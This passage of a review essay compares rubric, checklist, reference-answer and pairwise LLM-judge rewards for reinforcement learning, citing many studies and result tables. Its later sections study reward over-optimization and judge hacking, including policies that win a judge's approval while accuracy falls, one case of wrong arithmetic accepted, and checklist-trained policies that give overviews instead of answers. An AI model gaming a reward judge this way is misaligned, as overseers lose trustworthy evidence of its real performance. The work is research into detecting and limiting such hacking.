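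The evidence on static judging accuracy is more consistent. The team took about 3,000 HealthBench conversations, each with a clinician-approved answer, and had o3 write a slightly worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning. They then checked how often each judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and the smaller judges improved most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less. The test probably favors reference-based rubrics, because the approved answer was likely also the reference used to write the rubric. If so, the rubric lists features of the answer that the judge is supposed to prefer.

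### How far to trust these results

A relative gain of 7% on GPQA-Diamond is only two or three points for a policy that gets about 35% of the questions right, or about five questions out of 198. The error bars overlap. Each policy took the test ten times with the answer options in a different order, so the bars show how much the option order matters, but not how much the result would change if the team trained the policy again. *Judging the Judges* used the same science rubrics with a different policy and found that changing the judge moved GPQA-Diamond accuracy by about six points, more than twice the gain that Gunjal and colleagues attribute to rubrics. The GPQA result is therefore weak evidence that a rubric made the policy better at science.

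The paper reports two HealthBench scores, 35.9% and 37.2%, for rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers. They appear in separate sets of results with matching descriptions. If the setups were the same, differences of about a point between single runs mean little. In that case, the ranking of the rubric writers is mostly noise, and so is the 1.1-point lead of synthetic rubrics over the physicians' own. The 8-point gain from a rubric without a reference answer is much too large to be explained by this noise.

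More seriously, HealthBench grades against criteria, so it may favor policies trained on criteria. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also both judged the policies in training and graded them on the test. Rezaei and colleagues showed untrained models the rubric and found that scores of this kind are very sensitive to coverage. In their experiments with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, self-distillation reached its best quality with answers about half as long as those from GRPO, so some of the length that rubric training adds may be unnecessary.

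The physicians' rubrics did no better as a training signal than synthetic rubrics written from a reference answer, which counts against the worry that rubrics help mainly by matching the test's format. If that were the main benefit, the physicians' rubrics should have been clearly the best, since the same benchmark's physicians wrote the test. But synthetic rubrics are also lists of specific points, so the comparison can't rule out an advantage that both kinds share.

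### Question-specific rubrics across seven tests

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on a much wider range of tests. Its questions came from ordinary web documents and PDFs of the kind developers use for pretraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each document and wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric in one pass. Filtering left about 102,000 questions in ten domains, with an average of 11 criteria each. About a quarter of the criteria were penalties.

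The team used GRPO to train four versions of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. For the first version, the judge gave each answer an overall score without criteria or a reference answer. For the second, it applied general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every question. For the third, it compared each answer with a reference answer, and for the fourth, it used a rubric specific to each question.

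| Test | Overall score | General rubric | Reference answer | Question's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 34.2 | 45.7 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
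| Average | 49.5 | 51.8 | 46.3 | 52.7 |

On average, the question's own rubric beat the overall score by 3.2 points, and the general rubric fell in between. Nearly all of that gain comes from IFEval. Over the other six tests, the four rewards' averages are less than a point apart, at 52.8 for the general rubric, 52.3 for the question's own rubric, 52.2 for the reference answer and 52.1 for the overall score.

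The IFEval gap still supports the first reply to the skeptic, that a judge can have all the information it needs and use it badly. IFEval prompts state their requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden term, so the judge without a rubric could read everything the rubric would have listed. It apparently gave those requirements too little weight, and the policy learned to neglect them too. A version that only continued pretraining on the same documents scored 39.4, five points above the one trained on overall scores. Training with the reference-guided judge hurt IFEval scores far more, probably because resembling a trusted answer has little to do with obeying a format.

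The results on HealthBench are the opposite of what Gunjal and colleagues found. Of the four policies, the one trained with the question's own rubric did worst, three points below the one trained with an overall score, and the one trained with the reference answer did best. Training on rubrics evidently doesn't guarantee success on a test that uses rubrics, which weakens the suspicion about matching formats. The results also weaken the claim that rubrics suit medicine particularly well.

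The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Only about 14% of the *ARES* questions were medical, and *ARES* used explicit aggregation, which was the weaker method in the preprint of *Rubrics as Rewards*. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Gunjal and colleagues saw a gain from rubrics of only 0.8 points. No run tests any of these differences separately. The *ARES* results also lack error bars, so one-point differences on individual tests could be due to chance.

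In the same study, a policy trained to imitate the reference answers averaged 49.7, about the same as the one trained on overall scores. For this policy and judge, reinforcement learning on the judge's overall scores was no better on average than imitation.

### Rubrics for feedback on research papers

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, used a far stronger judge, so their study tests whether rubrics help only weak ones. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to comment on computer science papers. Given a paper and a type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, the model had to state the problem and then suggest a specific revision. The training data came from public peer reviews and the paper authors' replies, because a reply often shows what could be done about a complaint.

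The team first trained the policy to imitate good feedback, then continued with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. For each training example, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric after reading a human-written reference, a reference of its own and several of the policy's outputs, which showed where the policy tended to fail. Each rubric has hard constraints and weighted softer requirements, and an answer that breaks a hard constraint receives a reward of zero.

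The table gives GPT-5.4's scores for the finished policies.

| Training | Problem: technical accuracy | Problem: overall | Revision: actionability | Revision: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, one fixed rubric for the task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, judge's direct score | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, rubric for each example | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

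The rubrics written for each example beat the direct score by 2.7 to 5.2 points, so a strong judge also gained from a rubric. With the same judge, the fixed rubric did worse than the direct score on all four measures, perhaps because a fixed list leaves out too much. It also did worse than imitation alone on three of the four.

However, the example-specific rubric drew on a human-written reference, and the paper describes no run in which the judge read that reference without a rubric. The gain over the direct score could come from the reference rather than the rubric, as it mostly did in the preprint of *Rubrics as Rewards*.

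GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, scored the policy's answers and graded the final test, so a policy could raise its test score by matching GPT-5.4's preferences. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report human judgments on 200 examples, which largely agreed with GPT-5.4's. But those judgments compared the finished system with other systems, such as GPT-5.1, so they don't show whether the rubric reward works better than the direct score.

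### Checklists and averaged ratings

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison between checklists and a judge that gives a single overall score. The overall score was the average of 25 ratings from 0 to 100, so random error in a single rating can't explain its results. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the checklists and judged the answers, as the no-new-information argument assumes.

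The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The policy wrote two answers to each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The judge scored both answers on every item of the instruction's checklist, again averaging 25 ratings per item, and the answer with the higher weighted average was marked as better. The team kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

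A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the checklists in two ways. In the direct method, it read only the instruction. In the other, it also read answers of varying quality from four smaller Qwen models and listed the ways an answer could fail. The smaller models can't have supplied much knowledge, but their mistakes gave the larger model examples of failure to work from.

The table also includes a judge that rated four general qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) and averaged the ratings. The IFEval score is the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction, under the test's lenient scoring. The FollowBench score is the share of individual constraints satisfied. AlpacaEval is a chat test, reported here with its correction for answer length.

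| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard (chat) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Overall rating | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four general qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Checklist from the instruction alone | 74.3 | 84.3 | 82.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Checklist from the instruction and sample answers | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

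Training on the overall rating made the policy worse on all five tests, while training on the better checklists improved it on all five and beat the overall rating by 3 to 8 points on each. Both rewards came from the same judge, so averaging 25 ratings did not make up for the missing checklist. Varying the number of ratings per item from 3 to 25 made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench, which fits the earlier point that repeated ratings from one model share most of their errors.

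One of their examples shows such a shared error. A user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of words from several languages. When asked for a single overall score, the judge gave both answers an average of 100 out of 100 over 25 ratings. When given a checklist that asked whether the text was in Spanish and accurately translated the sentence, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the jumble 0. The judge could tell the answers apart, but the general request for a rating didn't prompt it to check the translation.

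The checklist written from the instruction alone tests the skeptic's argument most directly, and the result is mixed. Training on it beat training on the overall rating by 8.2 points on InFoBench but by only about one point on IFEval and FollowBench, where it did no better than the starting model. InFoBench scores an answer by splitting the instruction into separate requirements, much as a checklist does, so the one large gain is on the test that most resembles the training signal. Using sample answers to write the checklist brought gains on the other tests. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that sample answers add information that the instruction doesn't contain.

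The checklist reward also used programs, which the plain judge lacked. When a program could check an item, the system wrote one, ran it, and averaged its result with the judge's score. The researchers tested this on FollowBench, measuring the share of prompts on which the policy satisfied every constraint. The starting model scored 71.4%. Training on the judge's checklist scores alone raised this to 73.8%, training on the programs alone to 73.6%, and training on both to 75.3%. Training on the overall rating gave 70.3%, about 3.5 points below the judge's checklist scores alone. That gap may be unreliable because the paper prints identical results for the overall rating and the four-quality judge on three of the five difficulty levels, which looks like a copying error in one of them.

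When the policy was a base model without instruction training, it satisfied every constraint on fewer prompts with the programs (51.7%) than without them (55.3%). Imitating ordinary chat data gave 55.8%, so checklists had no advantage over imitation for this model.

The researchers also added one requirement of their own to every checklist: the response must address the request directly and have a suitable tone. They added it because, in early experiments, policies trained on checklists alone sometimes produced an overview of the answer instead of the answer, which satisfied many items without doing the task. The added requirement carries the maximum weight. Although the system otherwise relied on a model's own standards, a person still had to notice this problem and write a rule against it.

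These results only partly support the title's claim about reward models. Training with Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, produced higher scores than training with checklists on both chat tests (55.1 on Arena-Hard and 41.5 on AlpacaEval), but it lowered the policy's score on FollowBench. Skywork also judged fixed answers much more accurately than the checklists on RewardBench. On the reasoning portion, it picked the better answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the checklists. This accuracy did not make it a better training signal for following instructions.

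### What each study controlled

All four studies found some advantage for rubrics written for each question. Fixed general criteria gave less consistent results. They matched the Likert judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, beat the overall score in *ARES*, did worse than it in *ACTREVIEW*, and had mixed effects in the checklist study. This is some evidence that breaking a judgment into parts is not enough on its own and that the parts have to fit the question. Reference-guided judges did well on medical questions and badly on instructions, but only two of the studies included one.

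The table sets out how closely each experiment isolated the rubric.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Not separated from the rubric's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine and science | Policy, GRPO, GPT-4o-mini as judge, prompts | No rubric, reference answer, generic rubric, question's own rubric | Random differences between training runs; the judge's lack of room to reason |
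| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench prompts | Policy, training conversations, test | Reward, and where the rubric came from | The match between rubric training and a rubric-graded test |
| Gunjal and colleagues, rubric writers | Policy, judge, no reference answer | Model that wrote the rubric | Noise about as large as the differences between most writers |
| Gunjal and colleagues, judge sizes | Policy | Judge, with or without a rubric | Noise, for the two middle-sized judges |
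| *ARES* | Policy, GRPO, Qwen3-32B as judge, questions | Overall score, general rubric, reference answer, question's own rubric | How many separate judgments each answer received |
| Ma and colleagues | Policy after imitation training, GRPO, test | Direct score, fixed rubric, rubric for each example | The human reference behind each rubric; GPT-5.4 as both trainer and examiner |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Policy, DPO, Qwen2.5-72B as judge, 25 ratings per score | Overall rating, four general qualities, checklist | Programs, the added requirement and more ratings per answer |

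## Comparisons of rubric scoring and pairwise judging

Rubrics written for each question usually outperform a judge that gives one overall score. A pairwise judge is harder to outperform, because deciding which of two answers is better is often easier than scoring either one, and it requires no written standard. Comparisons also suit GRPO, which uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers.

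### What a pairwise judge gains and lacks

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on training agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning, describes how scoring each answer separately fails as a policy improves. The policy's answers become more alike, and their scores bunch into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the team scored one group of answers repeatedly, the scores for a single answer varied about as much between repeats as the scores varied between answers. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which magnifies this noise. The repeated scoring covered one example prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Sunkavalli found that repeats added little variance to essay grades, but essays by different students differ far more than sixteen answers from one model.

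A judge that sees two answers side by side notices small differences, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's pairwise choice about 35% of the time, compared with about 9% when the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7.

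In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the prompt limited the judge to that criterion. Four open models declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Separate scores are less affected by distractions partly because they are coarse, which also makes them miss real differences. In training, a pairwise judge that rarely declares a tie would push the policy toward the more assertive of two equally good answers.

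Pairwise verdicts also lack a scale that different prompts share. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, gives each answer a score θ and sets

probability that answer i beats answer j = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Adding 5 to every θ in the group changes nothing, because only differences appear in the formula. A group of eight dangerous answers and a group of eight excellent ones would therefore have the same average share of wins, one half. A bare verdict also comes without a reason, so a developer can't tell which flaw made an answer lose.

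### Turning comparisons into a reward

The simplest conversion is the win rate. For a group of G answers, the judge compares every pair, and

reward of an answer = (wins + ½ × ties) / (G − 1)

Of the three invented answers to the sodium bicarbonate question, a judge with the relevant medical knowledge would prefer A to both others and B to C, because C recommends the wrong dose. The weighted rubric had ranked C above B. The pairwise rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so GRPO reinforces A, discourages C and does neither to B. A judge without knowledge of the correct dose could easily prefer C to B, because comparing the answers doesn't supply that knowledge.

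Comparisons can also form a cycle. The judge might prefer A to B for its warning, B to C for its dose, and C to A for its arithmetic. Each answer then wins once, so all three rewards are 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles cycles by asking the judge about each pair several times and then finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of its judgments.

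Their study uses no written rubric. It compares win counts with an older conversion, which uses the judge's probability of preferring an answer over a reference answer. If the judge reasons before choosing, that probability tends to move close to 0 or 1 and shows little about how much better the answer is. Win counts raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux. A pairwise judge's advantage can therefore disappear when a trainer converts its verdicts into a score for each answer.

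The table gives the number of judge calls for one prompt with 16 sampled answers and an average of 7.5 criteria, as in the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues.

| Method | Calls | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Likert judge, or implicit aggregation of a rubric | 16 | one per answer |
| Explicit aggregation of a rubric | 120 | 16 × 7.5 |
| All pairs, each in one order | 120 | 16 × 15 / 2 |
| All pairs, each in both orders | 240 | 2 × 120 |
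| All pairs, with a separate call for each criterion | 900 | 120 × 7.5 |
| One single-elimination tournament | 15 | every answer but the winner loses once |

Explicit aggregation and all-pairs comparison both take 120 calls for 16 answers, but this is a coincidence. Rubric calls grow in proportion to the number of answers, while pairwise calls grow with its square. For 8 answers, explicit aggregation takes 60 calls and all-pairs comparison takes 28. For the 64 answers used in *DeepSeekMath*, they take 480 and 2,016. Compute can differ even when the number of calls is the same. At 16 answers, the pairwise judge reads each answer 15 times, while the explicit rubric judge reads it 7.5 times on average.

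A tournament needs few comparisons, but an unlucky pairing can eliminate a good answer early. ArenaRL reduces that risk by first comparing every answer with one reference answer, then using the results to seed the bracket.

### Training with the same judge

Few experiments train one policy on rubric scores and another on pairwise verdicts from the same judge. In the three below, the pairwise judge also read a rubric, so the experiments compare two ways of applying one.

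*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria per question, and the policy wrote eight answers to each question. Depending on the reward, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers singly, in pairs or in groups of four. The same judge also graded the trained policies on Deep Research Bench, a test of long reports.

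| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Implicit aggregation | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Explicit aggregation | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Explicit, with each criterion's scores normalized before adding | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, range over ten settings | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 |

The win rate beat ordinary rubric scores at both points, but by the second pass, explicit rubric scores combined with normalization had caught up with it. Normalizing keeps a criterion with widely spread scores from dominating the total, so part of the pairwise advantage may come from avoiding a poor method of adding up scores.

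The best tournaments scored higher still, but each result comes from a single training run, and scores vary erratically with the settings. In one design, running the tournament two, three and four times gave first-pass scores of 50.0, 42.6 and 49.9, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret here. When a different judge later graded the first-pass policies, the policy trained on win rate still beat every policy trained on rubric scores, the closest by 35.5 to 33.5. On HealthBench Professional, the lead shrank to about a point. Training with all-pairs comparison took 89 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the methods that score answers separately.

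*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on ordinary chat requests, with Qwen3-8B as the policy and a newer, 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Each request had three to five criteria. The last row shows results for the paper's own method, which compares every pair of answers on each criterion separately.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
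|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole rubric | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| One score per criterion, normalized | 67.6 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Win rate, whole rubric | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Win rates per criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

Replacing a single rubric score with a single pairwise comparison, using the same rubric, raised the average by seven points. Nearly all of the gain came on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which rate a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's. WritingBench, which grades against criteria, changed by one point. Pairwise training may therefore have an advantage on pairwise tests, just as rubric training may have one on HealthBench. The judge used in training also graded all four tests.

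Splitting the comparison by criterion added only 1.2 points and took 112 calls per prompt instead of 28. The gain depended on an unusual formula, which rewards an answer for being close to the best result in its group on every criterion and far from the worst. With a weighted average of the win rates instead, the score fell to 59.8, below that of a single comparison on the whole rubric.

None of these experiments includes a pairwise judge with no rubric, the comparison that would matter most to the skeptic. The closest is the Meta study by Shen and colleagues, in which ordinary synthetic rubrics were hardly better than direct preference judgments as a reward.

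### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a February paper from Alibaba, write a new rubric for each pair of answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. An LLM judge lists the differences in meaning between the two answers.
2. Following a fixed set of general guidelines, which the team calls a meta-rubric, it turns those differences into weighted criteria.
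3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better).
4. A formula outside the judge takes the weighted average of these verdicts.

The system repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and records a tie if the two results conflict. OnlineRubrics also drew criteria from pairs of answers, but then scored each answer separately.

The judge receives no extra training, but human preferences shape the guidelines. A second model proposed edits to the guidelines, and the team kept the versions that best matched human choices on about 2,000 labeled pairs, which didn't overlap with the test sets.

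With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the system averaged 89.4% on four tests of picking the better answer, compared with 84.3% for the strongest open reward model. With a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 82.6%, compared with 77.6% for a reward model built on the same model. The table shows how accuracy on two of the tests changed when the team altered one part of the system at a time.

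| Version | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences, Chinese subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No separate step for listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Guidelines before the team refined them | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing the criteria without seeing the answers lowered performance by 4.5 and 6.8 points, about as much as removing side-by-side comparison. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found at Meta, since a rubric written from the prompt alone can't anticipate what will separate two particular answers. But the baselines don't include the same Qwen model choosing between answers without guidelines or criteria, so the results show which parts of the system help one another, but not how much the whole system improves on a plain pairwise judge.

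The team also trained an in-house policy with this judge. Comparing every pair of answers would have been too slow, so the system compared each answer with another drawn at random from its group. It also added or subtracted points for requirements that a program could check. Across five tests, the policy averaged 68.4 when trained with a reward model, 69.4 with the same guidelines applied to one answer at a time, and 71.3 with pairwise comparison.

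The 1.9-point gap between the last two comes mostly from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model grades writing, where the scores were 49.4 and 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, pairwise training did slightly worse.

### Giving comparisons a common scale

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a September 2026 paper from Cohere, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues use a rubric to supply the scale that comparisons lack. They worked on search ranking, which orders documents by relevance to a query, and trained no policy. An LLM judge first rated documents in batches of ten, and the system used only the differences between ratings to fit a Bradley–Terry score θ for each document. The judge then checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria, which ranged from being on topic to treating the topic in depth.

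The same criteria apply to every query, so they can serve as a common ruler. The researchers used item response theory, the model from educational testing that Yazdani and colleagues applied to rubric verdicts, to find two numbers for each query: a stretch t and a shift a. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = t × θ + a

If a query's documents mostly fail the criteria, the shift lowers all their scores. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80, using grades from 46 paid annotators. The questions the annotators answered were designed to resemble the criteria, which probably helped the calibrated scores match their grades.

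Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, because t is always positive. The rubric alone left many documents tied. Three other language models compared the top ten documents from the combined method with the top ten from the rubric alone. When they had a preference, they chose the combined list at least 80% of the time.

For policy training, the formula has an awkward consequence. GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels both a and t:

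(t × θ + a − average of (t × θ + a)) / (t × standard deviation of θ) = (θ − average of θ) / standard deviation of θ

The advantages are the same as they would have been without the rubric. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using a curved version of the score as a training reward, which would change the gaps between answers' rewards, but they did not test it. An absolute standard could still help a developer track whether answers are improving, or skip prompts on which every answer is bad. Yang and colleagues couldn't use their tournament reward to monitor progress because each answer's opponents kept changing.

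*ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for medical questions, combines the formats the other way around. The rubric scores every answer, and a pairwise judge is used only when all eight answers in a group receive identical rewards, because GRPO would learn nothing from them. The judge compares the answers in four pairs, using the rubric but also checking for medical errors the rubric omits. The system accepts a preference only if the judge makes the same choice when the two answers are swapped.

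These hybrids make sense because comparisons rank similar answers, while a rubric records what a good answer needs regardless of the other answers in the group. For most of these systems, it is accurate to call a rubric a longer prompt, since the pairwise judges read a rubric too. But in *MatrixReward*, switching the judge from scoring answers to choosing between them changed the average by seven points, with the same criteria. Describing rubric rewards as AI feedback with a longer prompt is compatible with that result, since a comparison is still one model's opinion, but it gives no reason to expect it.

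## Whether rubric rewards hold up under long training

A reward that works in a short training run can fail in a longer one, as implicit rubric scores did in the second pass of the Tournament-GRPO experiments. Gunjal and colleagues stopped their runs at 300 steps, so their results can't show what longer training would have done.

Long training is the most important test of the dispute because the two sides expect different results. If a rubric only rephrases the judge's opinion, a policy should learn to exploit the judge about as easily with a rubric as without one. If the rubric ties the reward to something outside that opinion, the exploitation should come later or not at all. The reward can't show which happens, because, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out, a rubric's own score is "guaranteed to rise"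 in training whether the policy has improved or only learned the judge's quirks. Researchers therefore need a second measure that the policy doesn't train against, such as known right answers, a stronger judge or expert-written criteria.

### Why accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide

Developers often choose a judge by its static judging accuracy, which is how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Every answer counts equally in this test, but training makes the answers that the judge rates highly more common, so mistakes about them matter more.

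Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, put this into a formula. In their idealized version of training, the policy maximizes its reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge's scores have the same spread. Let q(u) be the true quality of an answer that the judge scores u. The trained policy's average quality is

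average quality = ∫ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

The table applies the formula to three invented judges. One is always right, one reverses the order of the best 40% of answers, and one reverses the order of the worst 40%. Both flawed judges put a random pair of the starting model's answers in the right order 84% of the time, so they would score the same on a static test.

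| Training pressure (1/β) | Perfect judge | Judge that reverses the best 40% | Judge that reverses the worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

A judge's mistakes about bad answers hardly matter, but when it makes mistakes about the best answers, quality rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. The numbers are only an illustration, because real judges make messier mistakes and many GRPO runs leave out the penalty.

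*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where answers can be checked. The policies were small Qwen models solving grade-school word problems. A judge saw each problem and solution, but no rubric or reference answer, and decided whether the final answer was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one solution that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A rubric that required the correct answer, 41, would have caught the error.

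Wang also trained the policies with rewards based on the known answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, a gain it had not made with any of the judges. The smaller policy's gain was too small to distinguish from noise, so the judges were not the only reason it had failed to improve with them.

Judges that were more accurate at the start generally held up better, but the relationship was loose. A Qwen judge and a Llama judge started with nearly equal scores, 0.844 and 0.842, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 86% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and the Llama judge accepted 76%. A larger Qwen judge that started at 0.885 accepted 47%.

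### Rubrics compared with reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, ran the most direct test of whether a rubric protects a judge during long training. They used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge, a stand-in for true quality, following a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023. The experiment had four steps:

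1. The gold judge scored answers to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others first reasoned at length, having learned to imitate the gold judge's own reasoning.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.
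4. The gold judge and the training judge both scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts as training went on.

The judges that didn't reason failed at every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but by the end of training the gold judge's scores had dropped. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and dropped later. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the drop.

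The team then gave a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind a rubric for each instruction. The gold judge wrote the rubrics from the instruction and a general set of scoring rules, without seeing any answers. The smaller judge read the rubrics both during its own training and when supplying the reward. Before it learned from the gold judge's scores, the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. After that training, the rubrics raised agreement from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained with the rubric-aided judge still hacked the reward in much the same way.

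The table compares the judges' static agreement with what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores over long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubric | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | fell |
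| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | fell |

A judge's static agreement with the gold judge hardly predicts whether it works in training. The rubric-aided judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but it still failed. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet the gold judge's scores kept rising during training with it.

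Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The gold judge gave higher scores to policies trained with the judges that reasoned for longer. When judges compared answers in pairs, one that reasoned produced a policy that did well under the gold judge, while one that didn't reason produced severe reward hacking. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long.

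Some of those high scores came from outputs that misled the judge, so they don't prove that the answers were better. The rubric result is more reliable because the gold judge's scores fell in that case. It is evidence against the idea that a rubric anchors the reward, at least when the rubric is written from the instruction alone and the judge gives one overall score. The study did not give a rubric to a reasoning judge or try explicit aggregation.

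The 19-point gain in agreement before the judge's special training still counts in favor of rubrics, because a written list did convey a stronger model's standard to a weaker judge. But once the judge had been trained directly on the gold judge's scores, the list added less than two points.

### Rubrics refined by comparing excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, reached the more favorable conclusion that rubrics "substantially mitigate" over-optimization. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on health, finance and general prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini judged each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of those judgments. They mainly measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model that reasons before it answers. They also scored the trained models on HealthBench and on a finance test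 with criteria from experts.

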